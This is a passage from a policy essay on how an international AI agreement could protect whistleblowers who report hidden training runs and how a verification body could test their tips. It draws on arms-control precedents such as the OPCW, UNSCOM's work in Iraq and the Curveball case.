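If the inspected state refuses to cooperate, other members and the agency can still carry out the duties that they can perform outside that state. The remaining duties depend on pressuring the state to comply. Under the Model Convention, the executive council first asks the state to comply by a certain date. It can then inform the other members, recommend measures to their conference and, in grave and urgent cases, go to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. The General Assembly can only make recommendations on such matters, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto action by the Security Council. Going to the UN would therefore probably achieve nothing if the inspected state were the United States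 or China.

The AI draft makes any mistreatment of a whistleblower, or any leak of a protected name, a treaty violation in its own right. This addition is useful because the other members can respond to an arrest without first proving that the data centre exists. But proving that the arrest was retaliation may be just as hard.

Both drafts have gaps that a cheating state could exploit. The Model Convention makes it a crime to take part in a violation and requires members to try or extradite the people responsible, so an engineer who worked on the forbidden project could incriminate herself by reporting it. The agency may exempt people who confess before it learns of the violation from another source, but because it doesn't have to, she cannot know in advance whether confessing is safe. Weiss objects that the exemption also gives the agency an unusual power over prosecutions. Guaranteeing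 immunity to the first insider who comes forward would work better, perhaps with an exception for whoever ordered the violation.

The AI draft promises "incentives", but its whistleblower paragraphs set no reward. It bans criminal action against whistleblowers but, unlike the Model Convention, does not state that the duty to report takes precedence over secrecy law. A national court could therefore still convict someone under secrecy law, as the German court did in 1931. The draft also requires each state to run its own reporting channel, linked to the international one. Staff of a state-backed lab would need to know which channel would receive their report.

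### What treaties in force contain

The best-known treaty clause on whistleblowers is Article 33 of the UN Convention against Corruption, which has about 190 parties. It requires each state to "consider" legal measures to protect people who report corruption in good faith and on reasonable grounds to the competent authorities, so a state can comply without adopting any. The clause gives no right to report to an international body and no right to asylum.

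The main weapons treaties offer whistleblowers even less protection. Neither the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty nor the standard safeguards agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) protect an engineer who reports a violation to the agency's inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a site, but with the inspected state's representatives present. That is reasonable for technical questions, but it is a poor way to learn that a manager has been lying.

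Human rights law offers a stronger precedent. The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, lets an international committee visit prisons and interview people in private. Its Article 15 forbids officials to punish anyone for giving the committee information, "whether true or false". More than 90 states have accepted this, so governments can agree to let their citizens report on them to an international body.

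In 2017 the protocol's committee suspended a visit to Rwanda, citing obstruction and interviewees' fear of reprisals, and in 2018 it abandoned the visit. The committee's main sanction against a state that resists is publicity. The United States, China and Russia, which are among the states an AI agreement would most need, have never joined the protocol. They might accept a rule like the protocol's more readily in a treaty that also restrained their rivals, but nothing in their record suggests they would find it easy.

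### Refugee status

A whistleblower who leaves their country can ask for protection under the 1951 Refugee Convention. It covers people outside their own country who have a well-founded fear of persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. States that have joined the convention must not send a refugee back to danger.

Whistleblowers who seek asylum usually have to claim persecution for their political opinion, and the host state's courts decide whether a report expresses one. In 2000 an American appeals court held, in the case of Dionesio Grava, a Filipino customs officer who had exposed corrupt colleagues, that reporting one's superiors is not always political but reporting corrupt government officials can be. The same year, a Canadian appeals court took a broader view in the case of Klinko, a Ukrainian who had complained about official corruption.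 It counted as political any opinion on a matter in which the state may be engaged.

An engineer who reports that her government is breaking a treaty easily meets the Canadian test. Under the American approach, she would also need to show that the government wanted to punish her for her opinion, not just for disclosing a secret. Her government would say that every country prosecutes people who reveal military secrets, and fear of ordinary prosecution does not make someone a refugee. An AI agreement that made reporting lawful would weaken this argument, because prosecuting her would then break the treaty. Treaty protection could therefore help whistleblowers who flee abroad, even if their own government ignored it.

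The largest practical limit on asylum is that applicants must first leave their own country, because most countries do not grant asylum in their embassies. The Chinese astrophysicist Fang Lizhi and his wife, Li Shuxian, took shelter in the American embassy in Beijing in June 1989, after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. They stayed for more than a year before the Chinese government let them leave.

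Ordinary refugee policy can also change too quickly to support a promise made years ahead. The United States reduced its annual ceiling for refugees arriving from abroad from 125,000 in fiscal 2025 to 7,500 in fiscal 2026. Members of an AI agreement could instead reserve a small number of places for whistleblowers outside the general quota.

### Special visas and witness relocation

Beri and Baker suggest giving foreign whistleblowers S visas, which the US Congress created in 1994 for informants. A law-enforcement agency has to request the visa, so whistleblowers cannot apply on their own. It can cover the informant's spouse, parents, and sons and daughters of any age, which is unusually generous. But the informant must have information about a criminal or terrorist organisation. A foreign government that conducts a secret training run may not count as either, so Congress would probably have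 to add a category for treaty violations. Smuggling chips out of the United States is a crime, so whistleblowers who report it fit the existing law better.

The CIA has a separate route under a 1949 law. Its director and two other senior officials can admit someone for national security or intelligence purposes, even if immigration law would normally exclude them. This suits a whistleblower who has to move quickly, but it also makes it easier for the inspected state to call that person a spy.

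International courts also relocate witnesses. The International Criminal Court (ICC) has a unit that assesses threats and, as a last resort, moves people to another country. The court has no territory, so it depends on states that volunteer to take witnesses, and about two dozen have signed agreements to do so.

Its case against Uhuru Kenyatta shows how little this helps when the accused runs the government. Kenyatta became president of Kenya in 2013 while facing charges, which he denied, over the violence that followed the 2007 election. The prosecutor dropped the case in December 2014, saying that some potential witnesses had died and others were too frightened to testify. The court later found that Kenya had failed to cooperate with the investigation.

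| Route | Relatives it can cover | How many people |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum in the United States | Spouse and unmarried children under 21 | About 54,000 people received it in fiscal 2023; the figures do not identify whistleblowers |
| S visa | Spouse, parents, and children of any age | Up to 250 informants a year; actual use has stayed below the limit |
| CIA admissions | Immediate family | Up to 100 people a year, including relatives; actual numbers are secret |
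| ICC relocation | Relatives at risk | No regular public count |

None of these figures measures how many people reported a treaty violation and reached safety, but they suggest that a shortage of resettlement places would not be the main obstacle. If an AI agreement produced 20 credible whistleblowers a year, each with three relatives, its members would have to resettle 80 people a year between them.

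### The Iraqi scientists

The UN once tried to combine inspections with an offer of safety. Security Council Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, ordered Iraq to give inspectors private access to anyone they wanted to interview about its weapons programmes. It also allowed inspectors to hold interviews abroad and help interviewees and their families travel there. A US bill sponsored by Joe Biden would have admitted up to 500 Iraqi scientists and technicians who provided reliable information, along with their families. It passed the Senate the same month but never became law.

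No one left Iraq for an interview under the resolution. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, said they would not abduct anybody or act as a defection agency. Iraqi families are large, so a scientist who accepted an invitation abroad would also have endangered many relatives who stayed behind.

By 7 March 2003, Blix's team had asked 38 people in Iraq for private interviews, but only ten had agreed to its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Blix planned to request interviews abroad soon, but the American-led invasion began less than two weeks later.

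Many people took the scientists' reluctance as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. The scientists who had denied that such weapons existed had mostly told the truth. A verification body should therefore be careful about treating an employee's refusal to talk as evidence of a violation, because people who have nothing to reveal may still fear that their government will suspect them of revealing something.

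Mahdi Obeidi, who had led Iraq's programme to enrich uranium, buried plans and centrifuge parts in his garden in the early 1990s. He handed them over in 2003, after Saddam Hussein had fallen, and the United States resettled him with his family. He later wrote that he had kept silent out of fear for them. An offer of residence could not overcome that fear while the government still controlled whether they could leave.

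### One engineer's route out

Suppose an engineer works at a hidden data centre. Her husband is a teacher, and her widowed father lives in another city. She and her husband need official permission to go abroad, but her father does not. Suppose also that the AI agreement contains the protections in the two drafts.

1. **First contact.** She sends an anonymous tip and receives a code for later messages. This does not require the state's consent, but she needs a device that the state does not monitor.
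2. **An offer of shelter.** A lawyer abroad asks a host state to accept three unnamed people. The host state agrees, subject to checking their identities. The inspected state again has no say.
3. **Departure.** She applies to attend a conference and her husband applies for a holiday, while her father books a flight. The couple cannot leave legally without the state's consent.
4. **The inspection.** The verification body waits until the family is out before it acts on the tip. It needs the state's consent to enter the site, but not to wait.
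5. **Arrival.** The host state gives the family temporary protection, a new address and money to live on. Investigators can now question her in detail. The inspected state cannot prevent this lawfully, though it may try to find her.
6. **Permanent residence.** The host state grants this once it has checked her account, even if the inspected state has blocked the inspection.

The plan is most likely to fail at the third step, for example if officials let her leave but refuse her husband. She could then leave without him, stay and keep quiet, or stay and let the inspection proceed, and the agreement cannot make any of these safe. If the verification body waits until her husband can leave, the training run may finish before the inspection. The body should agree on a deadline with her before she gives it enough detail to act, because once it has that detail, other members may press it to inspect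 immediately. The Russian doping whistleblowers Vitaly and Yuliya Stepanov had more control because they left with their child before the documentary appeared.

States could agree in advance to let potential whistleblowers travel abroad. The agreement might allow the verification body to invite 50 randomly chosen engineers a year to interviews abroad, each with their household and parents. An invited engineer who wanted to report a violation could then leave without asking for permission that singled her out. A state could still refuse, but it would have to break an explicit rule before it knew whether she had anything to report. Most of the 50 would presumably go home afterwards. The right to travel would have to cover the whole family, because the state might otherwise order engineers to leave a child behind as security.

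If a whistleblower's father stays behind, the agreement can do little more than increase the consequences the state faces for hurting him. It could require the state to let a diplomat from a neutral country meet him in private every month, but the state would again have to consent. American asylum law would not reunite them quickly either. She could bring her husband as soon as he was able to leave their country, but she could sponsor her father only after becoming a citizen, which takes at least five years. The agreement should therefore define family more broadly than refugee law does.

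A whistleblower may still be in danger after she settles abroad. Her government may charge her with an ordinary crime such as fraud and demand her extradition, because many countries refuse to extradite people for political offences such as treason. It may also offer her a pardon to persuade her to return. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in 1995 and spoke to UN inspectors. He returned in February 1996 after he was promised forgiveness, and was killed within days. A host state should keep protecting the whistleblower and her family for as long as the threat lasts, regardless of what happens to the agreement.

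### Why a state might accept these clauses

A government that intends to comply can benefit from letting its citizens report violations. Its rivals are more likely to believe it is complying if thousands of potential witnesses are free to talk to them than if it only says so. It may also want to know whether its own army or labs are cheating. The treaty clause protecting these reports binds its rivals too, and gives their engineers a legal way to reveal violations its spies might miss.

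Rotblat thought that other countries would treat a refusal to join such a treaty as an admission of bad intentions. Refusal is informative only if few honest states would also refuse, which requires a clause that burdens them little. Suppose that 20% of states plan to cheat and that 90% of those reject the clause. If only 10% of honest states reject it, a state that rejects it has about a 69% chance of being a cheater. If 60% of honest states reject it because they fear espionage, the chance is about 27%.

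Spies could abuse treaty protection. A foreign intelligence officer could recruit an engineer, collect military secrets from her for years and tell her to claim whistleblower protection if the police caught her. Security services would oppose a rule that stopped them from arresting her. The protection should therefore cover only what a whistleblower tells the verification body about a suspected violation. It should not cover giving the same information to a foreign government, or taking model weights, code or unrelated secrets. Prosecutors could still charge people for those acts, but a state could then invent such a charge against a genuine whistleblower. An international panel would have to decide which charges were false, and the state would have to show the panel its evidence.

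Supporters can reply that intelligence services already try to recruit these engineers. A lawful channel gives someone troubled by a violation an alternative to approaching the CIA or its Chinese counterpart, and they would have to disclose much less information. But a government may reasonably prefer the present situation, in which it can at least jail the spies it catches.

The same rules also affect countries differently. An American engineer may be able to tell a journalist or a member of Congress about a violation, at some risk, while a Chinese engineer has fewer options at home. China could therefore think the clause would expose more Chinese secrets than American ones. The United States could fear the opposite, that its engineers would use the channel freely while Chinese engineers were too frightened to. Both could be right about their own losses, which makes it harder than it first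 appears to get them to accept a reciprocal clause.

Asylum could also draw AI talent away from the whistleblower's home country, because the states most able to shelter an AI engineer are often those that would most like to employ one. China's travel restrictions suggest that its government already worries about losing such people. An agreement could reduce the suspicion that asylum is being used for recruitment by requiring whistleblowers to be resettled in countries without a frontier AI industry, or by barring them from frontier labs for several years. Either measure would reduce the whistleblower's income, so the programme would have to replace what they lost.

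Negotiators who cannot agree on asylum could still agree to protect whistleblowers from punishment. Article 15 of the torture protocol does this in one sentence, without offering visas or money. A similar sentence in an AI agreement would oblige a government to say publicly, before any dispute arose, whether telling the inspectors about a violation is a crime, though it would not help anyone cross a border.

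## How a verification body would test a tip and act on it

A tip is only an allegation, so a verification body would have to test it before anyone accuses a state. No such body exists for AI. The table shows how one might work, based mainly on the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the agency that runs it, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| Stage | What happens | Who decides whether to continue | How the inspected state could block it |
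|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Staff log the tip and give the sender a code for later messages | Intake office | Flood the channel with junk, or cut it off |
| Check of the source's access | Investigators test whether the sender could know what they claim | Investigators | Arrest the people it suspects |
| Comparison with other data | Analysts compare the tip with declarations, chip records, power meters and satellite images | Investigators | Falsify declarations or tamper with sensors |
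| Request for clarification | The state has to explain the discrepancy | A member state or the governing council | Answer vaguely while it removes evidence |
| Inspection | Inspectors visit the site | The council | Refuse entry, or argue about which buildings they may see |
| Finding | The council judges whether the state broke the agreement | The council | Persuade allies to vote no or abstain |

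The first three stages can stay secret. The state will learn that it is under suspicion when it receives the request for clarification, so the body should finish those stages before sending it.

Suppose an engineer writes that a declared data centre runs a secret training job every night. Investigators could ask the sender how many racks stand in the main hall and when a power cut last stopped work, then compare the answers with what they already know. Correct answers suggest that the sender has worked there, though not that the secret job exists. If the lab has declared that those chips sit idle at night, the power meters should show a drop overnight, so steady power use would support the tip.

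The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives the CWC's rules for the next stage. A state has ten days to answer a request for clarification. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can have experts examine the evidence, and after 60 days the state that raised the concern can ask for a special session of all members. The CWC also lets a member skip clarification and request an inspection immediately. An AI agreement would need the same option, because a lab can delete its logs in minutes.

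The OPCW's staff establish the facts, while the Executive Council makes the political judgement about compliance (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*). Such a decision needs votes from two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, so 14 members can block it by voting no or abstaining.

The accused state may be one of the Council's 41 members. In November 2026 the Council was examining allegations that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons, while Sudan itself held a seat that runs until May 2027 (allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026)). The *Washington Post* had obtained videos, documents and text messages that reportedly described a secret stockpile of chlorine weapons and a list of targets. According to the Russian state agency Sputnik, some members had asked for clarification, and the OPCW had offered Sudan technical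 help.

The OPCW could do little more without a request from a member, because its staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). Someone who sends the OPCW evidence of a violation therefore needs a government to take up the case.

### How much a tip should change belief

Suppose that 5% of states cheat in a given year, and that a credible tip is ten times as likely if a state is cheating as if it is not. For example, the verification body might receive credible tips about 50% of cheating states and 5% of honest ones, since honest states also have employees who misunderstand things or lie.

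If the body assessed 10,000 such cases, 500 would involve cheating and 250 of those would produce a tip. The 9,500 honest cases would produce 475 tips. Only 250 of the 725 tips, or 34%, would be about a real violation.

The general rule uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the state is cheating than if it is not. Here the odds before the tip are 5/95, or about 0.053. Multiplying them by a likelihood ratio of 10 gives 0.53, a probability of 34%. A second, independent tip of the same quality raises the odds to 5.3, a probability of 84%.

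Suppose the second tip comes from a colleague who heard the story from the first engineer and would have repeated it whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the probability stays at 34%. An analyst who didn't know about the conversation would wrongly conclude that it was 84%. If the colleague had checked part of the story, so that the second tip was twice as likely if there was cheating as if there wasn't, the probability would be 51%.

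Investigators can check whether two tips share a source by comparing their mistakes. Two people who independently saw the same data centre should agree about its main features and differ on small points. If both give the same wrong date, one may have copied the other, or someone may have briefed both.

At a 34% probability of violation, roughly two out of three states inspected after a single tip would be innocent. That probability may justify an inspection but not an accusation. An inspection that finds nothing would not settle the matter either. If inspectors detect 80% of real violations and never report a false one, a clean inspection lowers the probability from 34% to about 10%, which is still twice what it was before the tip.

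### Kamel, Natanz and Curveball

Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan on 7 August 1995. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which was disarming Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, already believed Iraq was hiding a large biological weapons programme. On 1 July, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents but denied putting them into weapons.

According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq changed its story on 17 August and admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Inspectors did not interview Kamel until 22 August, so Iraq seems to have confessed because of what he might tell them. A defection can therefore expose a violation before the defector gives inspectors any evidence.

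Iraq blamed Kamel for the concealment. On 20 August an Iraqi general sent the inspectors to a farm that he said belonged to Kamel, where they found more than half a million pages in a locked chicken house. The Independent reported that the papers looked surprisingly clean for documents kept on a chicken farm. Iraq had probably staged the discovery, but the inspectors used the papers to make Iraq admit to a much larger programme for the nerve agent VX. They also noticed that important headquarters records were missing.

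UNSCOM's *Note for the File* on its roughly three-hour interview with Kamel records inspectors checking his answers against what they knew, though not always well. When he said that there had been very few biological warheads, the chief inspector asked "25?" and Kamel agreed, so his answer didn't reveal whether he knew the number himself. Kamel also said that Iraq had never flight-tested chemical or biological warheads, then added that there might have been a chemical test. Weeks later UNSCOM learned of three chemical flight tests, which shows that even a genuine insider can be wrong or evasive.

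Kamel also told them that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons, although it had kept blueprints and two missile launchers. Before the 2003 invasion, American officials cited his defection as a reason to distrust Iraq but left out this part of his account. Searchers later found no stockpiles, which supported what he had said. A verification body should give its council the parts of a source's testimony that favour the accused state as well as those that don't.

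In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. The group may have got its information from a foreign intelligence service, but outsiders could check the claim without knowing its origin. Satellite images showed large underground halls at Natanz, and in February 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency visited and saw centrifuges for enriching uranium.

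Iran replied that its agreement with the agency did not yet require it to declare the plant, since no nuclear material had arrived. Evidence from a workshop in Tehran was harder to explain. Iran did not let inspectors take samples there until August 2003, after it had renovated the building, but they still found particles of enriched uranium. A data centre would leave no comparable residue if its owner had wiped its records.

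The exile group that was right about Natanz was still an unreliable source. In 2015 it announced another secret enrichment site, but analysts traced its photograph of a heavy door, offered as evidence, to a safe manufacturer's website.

"Curveball" was the code name of Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks, and the Germans passed about 100 reports of his interviews to the United States. In February 2003, six weeks before the invasion, US Secretary of State Colin Powell used al-Janabi's claims at the UN to argue that Iraq was hiding weapons.

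His story had failed several checks by then. He described trucks entering a building, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. American analysts guessed that the wall was a deception. The Germans had warned that they could not confirm his account. Another informant seemed to support it, but American intelligence had already labelled that informant a fabricator. CIA officers could not question al-Janabi themselves until 2004.

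After the invasion, investigators found that he had lost his job in 1995, years before some of the events he claimed to have seen. He admitted in 2011 that he had invented the story. The hundred reports all came from one man, so they should have counted as a single tip.

### Planted tips and floods

A state could send false tips to damage a rival's reputation or to get inspectors into the rival's labs. In April 1995, UNSCOM and its nuclear colleagues received an apparent forgery of this kind by fax, the first page of a document on Iraq's nuclear work. The nuclear inspectors concluded that it was fake. Kamel later said it was full of mistakes and guessed that another country's intelligence service had written it.

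Planted tips make genuine ones less informative. In the earlier example, half of cheating states and 5% of honest ones produce a credible tip. If rivals also plant a convincing tip about 10% of all states, regardless of whether they cheat, those shares rise to 55% and 14.5%. One tip then raises the probability of cheating from 5% to 17%, about half the level it would reach without planted tips.

A cheating state might also send false tips about itself. It could describe a real building accurately, invent a violation there and let inspectors find nothing. After a few wasted visits, the council might ignore an engineer who reports a real violation. Checking whether the sender has inside knowledge would not expose the false tips, because the state knows every detail that an insider would know.

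Rotblat foresaw that a state planning a violation might flood the inspectors with false reports to discredit the system. He compared the problem to hoax bomb threats against aircraft, which disrupt public life but don't lead the police to ignore every call. He suggested disregarding anonymous reports, investigating each informant's good faith before acting, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies.

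A verification body could manage 10,000 junk tips a month with about ten full-time staff, assuming ten minutes per tip, and software could remove many duplicates first. The SEC already handles thousands of tips sent by just two people. A state could use AI to write more varied and plausible tips, but staff could ask each sender for a non-public fact about the site. This would stop most outsiders, though not the state that runs the site.

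Rotblat's rule against anonymous tips would mainly exclude people who fear prison. Nobody can punish an anonymous liar, but a name is a poor test of honesty. German intelligence knew who Curveball was, and a government can send an agent with a real name and a real job. Penalties for false tips have a similar flaw, since they would worry an honest engineer who might be mistaken more than an agent whose government would protect him.

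An anonymous tip can serve as a lead. It might justify a satellite photograph or a check of chip sales but not, by itself, an unannounced visit to a military base. If those checks support the tip, the case no longer depends on trusting the sender.

### Confirming a tip without exposing the source or the lab

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that requests a challenge inspection must include all appropriate information behind its suspicion, and the director-general sends the request to the inspected state. If the suspicion rests on one employee's account, the state could identify the employee. An AI agreement should let the verification body tell the state only the site and the rule it may have broken.

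The verification body should also limit what the council sees, because the council's members may include the accused state and its allies. But secrecy can also protect a bad source. Curveball's claims survived partly because the people relying on them could not examine him. A small panel from several countries could read the full file and tell the council how strong the evidence is. One panelist should be assigned to argue that the source is wrong.

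Investigators can often find other evidence for what a tip reports. If an engineer reports a data centre hidden in a warehouse, the body could buy thermal images of 50 warehouses in the region and look up recent orders for large transformers. It could then base its inspection request on the images and orders. The state may still wonder why anyone looked there, but a wide search gives it less reason to suspect an employee. This works only if the data centre's heat is visible in the images.

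A verification body can check a tip about a declared data centre during a routine inspection, without revealing that it received one. If inspectors visit four sites in a country every month, the body can put the suspected site on the next list in place of a randomly chosen one. The schedule looks normal to the state, and the average wait is about two weeks. Inspectors should ask the same questions at all four sites, and preferably not know which visit began with a tip, so that they can't reveal it by spending longer in one room.

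A visit prompted by a tip is harder to disguise as routine when the data centre is hidden, because it is not on any routine inspection list. The body would need the right to visit some undeclared buildings at random. Otherwise, every visit to one would suggest that somebody had reported it.

Labs also have secrets to protect. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets out "managed access", which lets the inspected state cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers. Inspectors at a chemical plant can still take samples, but most of the evidence at a data centre is on its computers, so a state that could log them off could hide almost any violation.

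Managed access also lets inspectors examine a random selection of buildings or rooms, an approach that suits data centres better. Suppose 30% of the racks are doing undeclared work. If inspectors pick ten racks at random and a test reliably shows whether each one's work matches the declaration, they have a 97% chance of finding at least one violation. They would need only a yes or no for each rack, without seeing the model or its data. If only 2% of the racks are involved, the chance falls to 18%, so a tip identifying which racks to test would be far more valuable.

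### Challenge inspections

The draft AI treaty's article on *Information Consolidation and Challenge Inspections*, which also contains its whistleblower clauses, would provide for much faster inspections than the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) does.

| | Draft AI treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start one | A member state, or the council using its agency's own analysis | A member state |
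| Vote | A majority of the council must approve | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the call for an inspection | Within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, after at least 12 hours' notice |
| Checks on what leaves | Officials may inspect people and vehicles | Inspectors may check vehicles, but not people or their private cars |
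| Inspectors | The inspected and requesting states must both approve them | No citizens of either state |
| Limit | 20 a year in each state, unless the council changes the number | No annual limit; 84 hours per visit unless the state agrees to more |

One clear advantage of the draft for whistleblowers is that its agency could put a tip before the council without a government sponsor. But its voting rule is weaker than the CWC's. On a council of 41, an inspection would need 21 votes in favour under the draft, while under the CWC it would go ahead unless 31 members voted against it. A powerful state would find it much easier to persuade 21 members to abstain than 31 to vote no.

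A state could also block an inspection by refusing to approve the inspectors. Under the draft, states are expected to agree on lists of inspectors in advance, but the text does not cover what happens if a state rejects everyone. A cheating state's allies could also use up the annual limit on inspections by requesting pointless ones at its legal sites early in the year, although the council could refuse those requests or raise the limit.

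Fast inspection matters more for some violations than others. The CWC's deadlines allow the state about five days between notice and access. A model with a trillion parameters might take up a terabyte, which can be copied in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Even the draft's 24 hours would be too slow to stop a lab from moving the model and deleting the original. Chips are harder to hide, because a data centre with 50,000 of them might have 700 racks weighing more than a tonne each, and satellite images could show the lorries used to move them.

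A longer delay can ruin even a good tip. In August 2025, weapons experts from Syria's former government told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) says that its staff asked the new government to keep the cylinders in place, and that the two sides postponed the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard, and promised to investigate. The new government was generally cooperating, and the loss may have been an accident.

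No state had requested a CWC challenge inspection by July 2025, 28 years after the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Accounts of the Sudan dispute in November 2026 do not mention one. Members have had occasion to request one. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted in the early 2000s that the United States had accused Iran of violations but had not requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the 2018 chemical attack in Douma instead of launching airstrikes.

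The voting rule cannot explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection, since it strongly favours the requesting state. Governments may fear revealing their sources, finding nothing or prompting an inspection in return. They have also had alternatives, such as the special missions the OPCW has sent to Syria, Ukraine and other countries under different arrangements. Disuse makes the first request look like a grave accusation, and it also leads states to neglect practical preparations. By May 2025, 51 of the CWC's 193 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter the country.

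An AI agreement could avoid this by making short-notice inspections routine. Each state with large data centres might have to accept five a year at sites chosen at random, in addition to any the council ordered. Inspectors would get practice, and states would find out early whether their visa and entry arrangements worked.
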